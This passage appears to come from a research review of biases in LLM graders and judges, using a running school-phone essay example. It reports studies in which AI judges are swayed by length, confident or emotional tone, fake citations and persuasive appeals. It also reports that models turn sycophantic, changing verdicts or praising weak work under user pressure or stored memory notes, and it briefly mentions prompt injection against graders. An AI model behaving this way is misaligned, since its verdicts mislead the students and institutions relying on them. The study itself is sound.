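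Llama preferred the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it preferred the shorter one. Claude preferred the shorter answer in six more pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. All five models are now well behind the best available, and their results differ so much that it would be risky to assume newer models share any one preference.

Soumik also cut some good answers short and asked the models to compare them with the complete versions. Each of the five models chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the 25 pairs, so even the models without a preference for padding can reward extra length when something important would otherwise be missing. But it is easier to spot an answer that stops abruptly than to tell a well-developed argument from one that merely sounds thorough.

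It is also hard to make an answer 2.8 times as long without adding an example or explanation that some readers would find useful. If the expansions contained new information, preferring them was partly reasonable. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers argued that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. They proposed comparing answers of similar length, to limit the influence of length without penalising the more informative answer.

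### Why the results differ

Duplicating text raised scores in one study and lowered them in another, probably in part because the graders work differently. A transformer trained to predict human scores can use anything in the text that correlates with high scores, including length. Walsh and Ivan's grader uses a regression on features chosen to represent particular skills. Repeating a suggestion for resolving a conflict doesn't demonstrate another skill, so extra words have fewer ways to affect the score.

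The texts also differed, since Walsh and Ivan's answers averaged 54 words and came from a test of skills other than writing, whereas Ravindran and Choi studied essay scoring. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the graders themselves without running both on the same texts. Choosing a newer language model might not be enough, since Soumik's five judges disagreed about padding even when given the same pairs.

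A preference for length can also do more harm in some tasks than in others. In short timed essays, longer responses are usually better developed, so a grader that prefers length will often agree with human raters. The same preference could be misleading for scientific papers, which may be longer because they have more appendices or a different format. It would be worse still for e-mails and summaries, where good writers try to be brief.

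When a model compares two answers, a slight preference for the longer one can decide the verdict, but the same preference might not change a score on a six-point scale. Soumik's figures therefore show how often a model preferred the longer answer, but they don't measure how many marks a student could gain by padding.

To help separate these explanations, a researcher could give the same grader four versions of the phone essay: the original, the one with the repeated paragraph, the one with the new paragraph on emergencies, and one that adds the point about emergencies but trims the wording elsewhere to keep the original length. A grader that rewards development should score both versions with the new point higher than the original. If the grader rewards only length, the repeated paragraph should raise the score, and the trimmed version should score the same as the original.

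## Confident tone, informal language and dialect

In the phone essay, the student wrote that phones "probably distract most students" and that a ban "might help." Without the hedges, the claims in the third version are that phones distract students and that a ban will help. This version sounds more confident, but "confidence" has several meanings that are easy to mix up.

A text is assertive if its wording sounds certain. This differs from how confident a reasonable reader should be, which depends on the evidence, and from the grader's confidence in its own score. The third version sounds certain even though its anecdotes justify only a tentative conclusion. A grader might still give it a 4 with high confidence because it resembles many other essays that got a 4.

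### When removing a hedge changes the argument

Removing the hedges may improve the sentence's style while weakening its reasoning. Many teachers would prefer the version without hedges because it is direct, and readers already know that an argumentative essay gives its author's opinion. But it also makes a bigger claim. "Probably distract most students" allows for students who ignore their phones. "A ban will help them concentrate" needs a reason to think they wouldn't find another distraction, and the writer gives none.

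Some hedges don't limit a claim. Deleting "I think" from "I think schools should ban phones" leaves the proposal unchanged. Some writers hedge to seem modest when they have no doubts. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that computational work on hedging hasn't distinguished this performed hesitancy from signs of genuine uncertainty. An automated count of words like "might" therefore doesn't show whether an essay is suitably cautious.

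Raters should ignore confidence only when it has no connection to the evidence. They can't ignore tone completely and judge the evidence alone, because evidence is strong or weak only in relation to a claim. Three anecdotes are decent support for the claim that phones distract some students, but poor support for the claim that phones distract all of them.

One could test whether a grader rewards a confident tone regardless of the evidence by writing four versions of a paragraph, pairing strong or weak evidence with a firm or cautious claim. If the evidence is a large and careful trial, the firm claim should score at least as well as the cautious one, since needless hedging is a fault too. If the evidence is an anecdote, the firm claim should score no better than the cautious one, and probably lower. A grader that prefers the firm claim by the same margin in both cases is responding to tone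 alone.

### How judges react to certainty and doubt

Experiments so far have mostly taken the simpler approach of changing the tone of answers whose quality is already known. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, introduced EMBER, a set of tests for language models that act as judges. They took the 20 most common expressions of certainty in recent models' output, such as "very confidently," and the 20 most common expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure." GPT-4o then worked these into existing answers, and people checked the results.

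In one task, the judge decided whether an answer to a factual question was correct by comparing it to a reference answer. The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Certainty added | Unchanged | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
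| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that expressed doubt, even though it was given the right answer. When answers expressed doubt, Llama 3 8B identified 87.2% of the incorrect ones, up from 46.8%, but only because it became more likely to reject answers in general.

In the other task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. With unchanged answers, Llama 3 8B was right 77.0% of the time. When the correct answer expressed doubt and the wrong one certainty, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, barely above chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%.

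In both tasks, most judges also preferred plain wording to explicit certainty, though GPT-4 Turbo was a partial exception. The third version of the phone essay drops "probably" without adding emphasis, so judges like these might raise its score, then lower it if the student added "I am very confident that."

Expressions of certainty or doubt seemed to make little difference to human judges. Groups of three judged 100 of the factual answers in each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% when the answers expressed certainty, 87.3% when nothing was added and 87.0% when the answers expressed doubt. But the judges also had reference answers, so this is weak evidence of how a teacher reacts to a hedged essay.

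The models in EMBER are old now, and later judges have varied a lot in how much tone affects them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had ranked and made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. After this change, 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 68.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. For seven reward models, the figure ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

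Some of these reversals are probably noise. Across the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to correct. On the other hand, the researchers discarded pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human ranking after the rewriting. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed the quality, but also any in which the tone alone had changed Gemini's verdict, so the remaining pairs may be unusually easy.

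When a question has a factual answer, recent LLM judges usually choose the right answer even if the wrong one sounds more confident. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave wrong answers assertive phrases like "It is definitively established that" and right answers tentative ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of 500 pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. Invented citations misled the judges much more often. When the wrong answer cited a fake study or institution and the right answer cited nothing, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude, 51.0% for Gemma and 71.2% for gpt-oss.

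A confident tone therefore misleads these judges less than the appearance of evidence does. A student trying to exploit them would gain more by inventing a survey about phones than by deleting "probably." However, tone is less likely to sway a judge that can already produce the correct answer. It could matter more in an essay on whether schools should ban phones, a question with no agreed answer.

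Emotional tone still has a large effect on automated judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges on pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The study mainly covered "typed decision models," which return a probability for each option instead of generating text. When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also biased, and tone affected them no less than it affected judges from 2024.

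Making an answer sound angry or fearful may also make it less clear, though, and clarity was what made the better answer better. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so some may have damaged the answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites with the same clarity could isolate the effect of tone.

In most of their tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A judge's low confidence in its own verdict is therefore a sensible reason to get a second opinion, although emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

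Good calibration does little to prevent a judge's bias toward assertive answers. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. If it gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence and 80 are right, its calibration is perfect, even if it chose the more assertive answer in all 20 mistakes.

### Two points for slang

In the fifth version of the phone essay, phones "mess with most kids' focus." Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much this sort of language lowers a grade. They wrote answers to 60 questions: 20 in mathematics, 20 in programming and 20 requiring an argumentative essay. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers and one in informal language, such as "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"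 in a maths answer.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored the 180 altered answers and the originals from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to assess only the content and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. On the essays, they did so anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
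| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A loss of 1.90 on this scale corresponds to about one point on a 1-to-6 scale, enough to lower the phone essay's score from 4 to 3. Most losses in mathematics and programming were close to zero.

Jadhav and colleagues report a very large Cohen's d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. However, they seem to have divided the average loss by the spread of the losses, not the spread of the scores. If so, d measures how consistent the penalty was. Since the scores were whole numbers, an average loss of 1.90 with a d of 4.25 would then require at least 16 of the 20 essays to have lost exactly two points.

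Twenty essays are enough to detect such a consistent penalty, but not to show that it applies to students' essays in general. The researchers wrote both the originals and the alterations, and may have added heavier slang than students use. Both models date from 2024. Their scores also correlated weakly with human scores (0.32 and 0.34), although the human scores ranged only from 7 to 10, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

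It is also debatable whether the penalty was a mistake. The prompt made style irrelevant, so the models failed at their task, which shows that an instruction does not always remove a bias. But content is much easier to separate from style in mathematics, where the answer x = 4 is the same however the student words it. An argumentative essay has no such answer to check, so the models may have applied a general standard for good essays that includes style. Slang can also make a claim vaguer, since "mess with" could mean anything from a moment's distraction to a ruined lesson.

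### Eleven first languages

Real students who write differently may also argue differently, so researchers have to work out which difference affected the score. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, by John Maurice Gayed, is the largest study of this kind on a fine-tuned open-weight language model. It covers 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 480 other essays, graded them. The public data give the human scores only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5), and the model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the human score.

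Within the bands, its scores depended on the writer's first language. Essays by German speakers averaged 0.55 standard deviations above other essays in the same band, and essays by French speakers 0.32 above. Essays by Japanese and Korean speakers averaged 0.34 below. In every band, speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones.

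These gaps affected which band the model put essays in. Of the essays that human raters had scored as low, the model also scored 66% of the East Asian ones as low, but only 48% of the European ones. It scored nearly all the rest as medium.

The training data don't seem to explain why the model's scores were low for Korean speakers and slightly high for Spanish speakers, since the two groups wrote nearly the same number of the training essays (56 and 52).

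This gap may not be bias, because each band covers a wide range of quality. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. So the German speakers' medium essays are probably closer to the top of the medium band than the Japanese speakers' are, and a perfect grader would score them higher. By Kelley's reasoning, errors in the human scores would add to the gap, because the German speakers are the stronger group overall.

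A rough calculation shows how much these two effects could explain. Suppose the human scores in each region follow a bell curve that fits its proportions of low, medium and high essays. The averages would then be about 3.6 for the European group and 3.1 for the East Asian group. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.8, which is plausible for an average of two raters, Kelley's formula alone contributes

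(1 − 0.8) × (3.6 − 3.1) = 0.1

points to the gap in every band. Adding the effect of where essays fall within the bands, a perfect grader would produce gaps of about 0.1 in the low band, 0.2 in the medium band and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the high band. That accounts for most of the actual gap in the high band and roughly half of it in the other two. The rest could be bias, or the real scores might not follow a bell curve.

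Gayed leaves the question open too, and says that the original scores or a second rating of some of the essays could help to settle it. But neither would reveal a preference that human raters share with the model. Gayed also cites an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 likewise overrated German speakers the most out of four groups. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of Gemma. Both models may be responding to something in the German speakers' writing, but we don't know whether it should count toward the score.

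### Whether standard English is part of quality

Dialect is not the same as informal language or bad grammar. In African American English, "My friend be checking his phone" means he does it habitually, whereas "My friend is checking his phone" could mean he is doing it now. A grader that treats this "be" as an error penalises a sentence that follows the rules of its dialect and conveys what the student meant.

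Language models tend to favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines six open-weight models and describes a preference for continuing a text with "I'm going to stay in my room" over the equally valid "Imma stay in my room," even when the user is writing in African American English. This preference may partly reflect what is common in written text. A model that predicts one wording also won't necessarily score the other lower.

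Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score texts, often gave texts in African American English lower scores than versions in mainstream English. The models also matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American English texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests, as its title says, that direct comparisons increase this bias, so graders that read one essay at a time may show less of it.

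Researchers sometimes test a judge for prejudice by telling it who wrote an answer, but this is a poor substitute for testing dialect. Lukassen and colleagues found that a note saying an assistant was, for example, Black or a refugee changed no more of the typed decision models' verdicts than a note saying "software engineer." They point out that identity usually shows in other ways, such as names and dialect.

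Whether a preference for standard English is a fault depends on whether standard English is part of writing quality. It is worth teaching because it helps people from different places understand each other, and because universities and employers expect it. A student who never learns it may be at a disadvantage later, even if graders at school didn't mark them down for it.

These reasons don't show that an essay in standard English is better argued, or even clearer to every reader. The student's classmates may understand "lock in", while the head teacher has to guess. Standard English is a convention, like driving on the right. It is no better in itself than other kinds of English, but students should know when readers expect it.

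It therefore seems best to treat standard English as a convention that some tests are designed to measure. The designers of those tests should tell students in advance that it will be graded, and ideally score it separately. The fifth version of the phone essay could then lose marks for formality but keep the original's score for argument. Separate scores help only if the grader can judge each quality independently, however, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues on shared controls suggest that this is hard for language models.

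### Prose written by machines

Language models write fluent standard prose, and LLM graders give it very high scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam. An LLM grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points and deducted one point from the other for spelling. Student essays averaged 18.2 points from the same grader and 13.95 from human graders. None of the 764 student essays got full marks from both human graders.

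These scores don't prove that the grader overvalues machine prose, because the machine's essays may have been better. The human readers in Park and Han's study also scored models' essays above students'. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that AI improved applicants' essays on a measure of quality calibrated to admissions officers' ratings. The essays were still penalised despite their higher quality scores.

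Showing that a grader prefers machine prose requires a comparison with human work that is at least as good. Such work still exists in some fields. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees. If a grader scored a model's work above an employee's better work on tasks like these, that would be much stronger evidence of a preference than the Estonian scores are.

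## Social pressure on the grader

The scholarship note under the fourth version of the phone essay is an example of social pressure, meaning anything that gives the grader a motive to award a higher score without making the essay better. A student can also flatter the grader, claim that an expert approved the essay or that everyone who read it liked it, or keep objecting to a score until it goes up. A program may not have motives in the ordinary sense, but language models learn from text in which people respond to pleas and compliments, so these might affect their scores too.

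Emotional appeals inside a persuasive essay are different. Suppose the student describes a classmate who read cruel messages under her desk during a maths lesson. Readers may pity the classmate, and their pity is relevant because it helps them see how serious bullying by phone can be. The passage may be overdone, but it can also make the essay better. The scholarship has nothing to do with phones, and it gives the grader only a reason to raise the score that is unrelated to the essay's quality.

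The same distinction applies to claims about popularity. "Most parents want a ban" is some evidence for the essay's conclusion, while "My whole class loved this essay" is addressed to the grader, who can't check the claim and doesn't need it because they can read the essay themselves.

### Seven appeals attached to wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested appeals of this kind on mathematics. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections, had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, and had people check the results. Fourteen language models, all now old, then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal. The researchers used seven kinds of appeal, each in five wordings.

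The table covers four of the judges (two sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on the six collections, which makes 24 cases for each kind of appeal. Hwang and colleagues report the average gain only for cases where the score rose. The last column averages all 24 published changes, including the decreases.

| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average gain in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
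|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the grader approved similar work before) | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity (the writer's effort deserves something in return) | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity (a grader with these values would agree) | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority (an expert checked the work) | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority (most people agree with the work) | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
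| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

If an appeal had no effect and scores varied at random, the score would rise in about 12 of the 24 cases. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity clearly raised scores more often than that. Appeals to pity did worse, lowering the larger Qwen model's scores on all six collections and GPT-4o's on five. These appeals also conceded that the solution might have limitations, which may have prompted the judges to look for errors.

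Some appeals raised every judge's scores, and in that sense Hwang and colleagues are right to conclude that all the judges were vulnerable to persuasion. But appeals often lowered GPT-4o's scores. Claims of majority support lowered them on all six collections, by up to 6.5%. Averaged across all seven appeals and six collections, GPT-4o's scores fell by about 0.7%.

They also suggest that an ideal judge might penalise attempts at manipulation. But penalising manipulation, like penalising essays for being written by AI, would make the score an inaccurate measure of the work's quality.

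Most of the effects were small. The solutions averaged about 3.5 points without an appeal, so a gain of 3.2% is about 0.11 points. If the judges gave whole-number scores, that is equivalent to roughly one solution in nine gaining a point. The largest single gain was GPT-3.5 Turbo's, from 3.88 to 4.19. The judges gave wrong solutions high scores even without an appeal, which may be a more basic problem, although some of the solutions may have deserved credit for correct steps.

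Combining appeals had a larger effect. On the smaller Qwen model, an appeal to consistency alone raised scores by an average of 2.4% and an appeal to identity alone by 1.5%, but the two together, the most effective of the 21 possible pairs, raised them by 7.8%. Telling the same model to ignore attempts at persuasion helped against some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because it often worked the appeal into its reasoning.

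### From mathematics to essays

Mathematics makes a clean test because a wrong solution stays wrong when the student adds an appeal to the grader. In an essay, a compliment to the grader can interrupt the argument, so a slightly lower score could be correct. An experimenter can avoid this problem by leaving the essay unchanged and putting the appeal below it, as in the fourth version.

The effects could be larger or smaller for essays. Appeals, like confident tone, might matter more when the question has no agreed answer. But a grader fine-tuned on student essays may have had few notes to the grader in its training data, so a note might affect the score no more than a few extra words would. Hwang and colleagues used only wrong solutions, so their results don't show whether an appeal can make good work look better.

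Very few studies have directly tested the effect of social pressure on essay scores. Walsh and Ivan tried padding, spelling errors and off-topic answers, but not social pressure. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* examined prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions for the program. That weakness is related, but giving the grader an order is different from making an emotional appeal. So there is little evidence on how the scholarship note would affect the phone essay's score, especially with current models.

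### When the grader knows whose work it is

More research exists on feedback, where just knowing that the author will read it can create pressure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which roughly means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways.

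Sharma and colleagues measured how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, and they didn't ask for scores. Some change in tone is reasonable, since a good teacher might describe a weak argument more gently to its author than to a colleague, but the verdict should stay the same. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tries to separate tone from verdict by comparing a model's independent judgement of a post with the position it takes when replying to the post's author. It counts only changes of position, not of style.

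Tone can still affect what students learn. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that automated feedback on writing was often upbeat for students described as unmotivated, while those described as motivated got more direct criticism. Upbeat feedback might encourage the unmotivated students, but it might also leave them less sure what to fix. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback on statistics exams that kept praising students whose answers were wrong.

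Recent models still change their verdicts. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 with a memory that carried over between conversations. In one conversation, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. The model wrote a note about the user. In a new conversation, with the note loaded, the user asked the model to judge some work.

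The notes made every model more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems when it was supposedly the user's. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5%, and GPT-5.6 in 93%, up from 65%. The effect on arguments was smaller. Claude Fable 5 missed the fallacy in 24.2% of flawed arguments, up from 18.7%. On flawed olympiad proofs, graded from 0 to 3, only two of the Claude models gave higher grades with the notes, by 0.18 and 0.11. Judges may be easier to sway when quality is harder to check, but the comparison is rough because choosing between two poems is a very different task from grading a proof.

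Liang and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of user, one who had been hurt by feedback that missed errors and wanted more rigour. When given notes from conversations with this user, Sonnet 5 claimed to find flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments and Fable 5 in 53.9%. Without notes, no Claude model did so in more than 4%. A request for honest criticism can therefore distort a judgement as much as a request for kindness. The test used only 40 sound arguments, but that is enough to detect a change this large.

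An exam grader that starts fresh with each essay has no such notes, but a tutoring program that remembers its students might. It could then give identical essays different scores because one student had once been upset.

Students can also influence a model by suggesting an answer. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the smallest model's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when the student mentioned the right one, it rose by about as much. GPT-4o changed much less. A tutor could justify some deference, since students are often right, but a grader can't use the student's answer as evidence of the correct one, because that is the answer it has to check.

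Newer models resist some kinds of pressure, but not consistently. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, rather than on papers. Many newer models were less likely to endorse an option when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 percentage points with "right?" but rose by 14 points with "maybe?". When users said they had already settled on an option, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by 24 points on average.

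These results suggest that a grader could pass a test with one kind of plea and fail with another that a student is just as likely to use. They don't measure errors, because agreeing about a cat's name isn't a mistake.

### Praise and supportive criteria

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often models praise people more than they deserve. Their basic formula is

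excess praise = max(0, P − W)

where P is the amount of praise in a reply and W is the amount the situation warrants. W rises with the quality of the person's contribution and falls with the ability one would expect of that person. Warm praise for a simple sum may suit a five-year-old, but it would be excessive for an engineer.

By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. The rate varied greatly by subject. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% in chemistry and 41.9% in moral reasoning, which is closer than chemistry to what students do in an argumentative essay.

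What counts as excessive is partly a matter of opinion. Two teachers with decades of experience reached 0.58 agreement with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model can praise an essay too warmly and still give it the right score. The formula also depends on who the person is, which suits feedback better than scoring.

Grading criteria can reward sycophancy without anyone intending it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics for judging chatbot replies by values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated users' views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

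The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on 20 such rubrics, and other copies to score well on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, and the second in 36.9%. The difference was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

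Few essay rubrics reward agreeing with the student. Asking a model for both a score and encouraging feedback in the same prompt may be a greater risk, since the request for encouragement could influence the score. *MAGIC* (2025), which describes an essay scoring system, includes a prompt telling the model that a low score doesn't harm the student and that an accurate one will help them improve, presumably to guard against leniency. The effect of the notes about rigour is a reason to check whether such an instruction makes a grader too harsh.

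### Revising a score after an objection

A grader that never revised a score would be no better than one that always gave in. Suppose it gives the sixth version of the phone essay a 4, with the comment that the student ignored parents who need to reach their children. The student replies that the paragraph before the conclusion addresses this. The grader should reread that paragraph and, if it overlooked the point, probably raise the score.

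A grader should judge an objection by whether it points to something in the essay. "Are you sure?" and reminders of how much the mark matters do not. Such an objection might justify a second reading, since students may object more often when a score is wrong. But repeating it after the second reading gives the grader no further reason to doubt the score, because the student could do that whatever the essay was like.

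Some good objections rely on facts outside the essay. A student might show that the rubric accepts anecdotes as evidence, or that a survey the grader thought was made up is real. The grader can check these facts, and they bear on how good the essay is. But a student who explains an argument she meant to include strengthens her case without improving the essay.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes yielding to pressure from updating on evidence. Eight recent models talked with a simulated user who pushed for a particular conclusion over five messages. The share of the 390 scenarios in which a model gave sycophantic replies ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position because the user insisted, was upset or claimed status. No model refused to change its position when the evidence called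 for it.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversations, because the researchers preferred scenarios that one of the models had already failed. The scenarios also cover everyday matters such as work and relationships, so they provide little evidence about scoring. Still, the errors were all in the same direction, which suggests that a grader open to objections is more likely to be too soft than too stubborn. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced yielding from 33% of scenarios to 5% on average. It also made most of the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings, which matters for a tutor but hardly at all for an exam grader.

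Researchers could test how a grader responds to objections by varying how much substance the objections have. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) does this for questions with definite answers, using objections that give full reasoning, partial reasoning, only a rival answer, or only an expression of doubt. With essays, researchers could also keep the objection the same and change the essay. For example, the student could point to a paragraph on emergencies that appears in only one version of the essay. A grader that raises the score for both versions isn't checking the objection against the essay.

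Formal appeals need the same distinction, because hardship can be a good reason to accept a late appeal without being a reason to think the work is better. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) has a language model decide grade appeals under written rules and varies how emotional the student's plea is. Under those rules, a personal story can't excuse a late appeal without outside verification.

Many real appeals succeed. In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, where people mark the essays, 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 raised the score. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that 74% of 185 appeals changed a grade after reviews that used language models. Some of those changes were meant to reflect students' effort as well as their understanding, which Close would reject.

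High success rates of appeals don't prove that the objections were sound. If raters' errors are random, a second score will be higher than the first almost half the time. Students who appeal have probably had worse luck than average, so more than half of their scores might rise even if nobody read their reasons. The reviewers might also have given in to pressure.

Only about 1% of the Estonian students appealed, and others may have had equally unlucky scores but said nothing. An exam board could check by rescoring a random sample of essays without telling the raters which ones were under appeal. If scores rose about as often for students who hadn't appealed, the board should improve its first scoring instead of relying on students to object.

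## Measuring and removing a feature's influence

A testing organisation that suspects its automated grader favours long essays can't check this just by comparing the average scores of long and short essays, because the long ones are usually better developed and may have fewer typos.

A better method is to change each essay's length and measure how its score changes. But if a language model does the rewriting, the longer version may score higher only because it has no typos. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

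### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed for reward models, avoids this problem by never comparing a rewrite with an original. To measure the effect of length, a researcher would:

1. Label each essay as long or short.
2. Have a language model shorten the long essays and lengthen the short ones, changing nothing else.
3. Have it reverse the change, starting from the rewrite.
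4. Score both rewrites with the grader, and subtract the shorter one's score from the longer one's.
5. Average these differences.

Write e′ for the first rewrite of an essay, e″ for the second, S for the score and n for the number of essays. Then

estimated effect = (1/n) × [Σ(S(e″) − S(e′)) over long essays + Σ(S(e′) − S(e″)) over short essays]

Both versions in each pair now have the language model's spelling and smooth phrasing, so these should cancel out.

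Suppose a grader adds 0.2 points for length and deducts 0.6 for typos. Essay A is long and has no typos, while Essay B is short, full of typos and somewhat weaker in content.

| Essay | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 (long) | 4.0 (short) | 4.2 (long) |
| B | 2.8 (short) | 3.6 (long) | 3.4 (short) |

Comparing the originals suggests that length is worth 1.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, because the rewrite that lengthened B also removed its typos. The average is 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites of each essay gives 0.2 for both A and B, which is correct.

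Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average, assuming that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, lengthening an essay mustn't fix more typos than shortening it. Their proof also assumes that the unwanted changes in both rewrites come from the same distribution, so the second rewrite mustn't add further polish. If it adds polish worth 0.1 points, A's difference rises to 0.3 and B's falls to 0.1. The average is still 0.2, but only because there is one essay of each kind. If three quarters of the essays were like A, the estimate would be 0.25.

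The second assumption is that the grader's response to the feature doesn't depend on the unwanted changes. A grader might reward length only in essays without typos. RATE would then estimate a large effect of length, because both rewrites are free of typos, but a student who makes many typos would gain nothing by writing more. So RATE measures how a grader responds to text that a language model has cleaned up, which may differ from how it responds to students' own writing.

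To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute a two-point loss to the opening vowel, whereas comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Over the whole collection, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates got steadily worse.

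### What RATE found about length

For several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short texts gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of poor measurement.

They also publish eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an online forum, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Most of the scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17. The long originals score 0.014 higher on average than the short ones. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average and is ahead in all eight cases. When the two rewrites are compared, the average difference falls to 0.002, and the longer version is ahead in only five cases.

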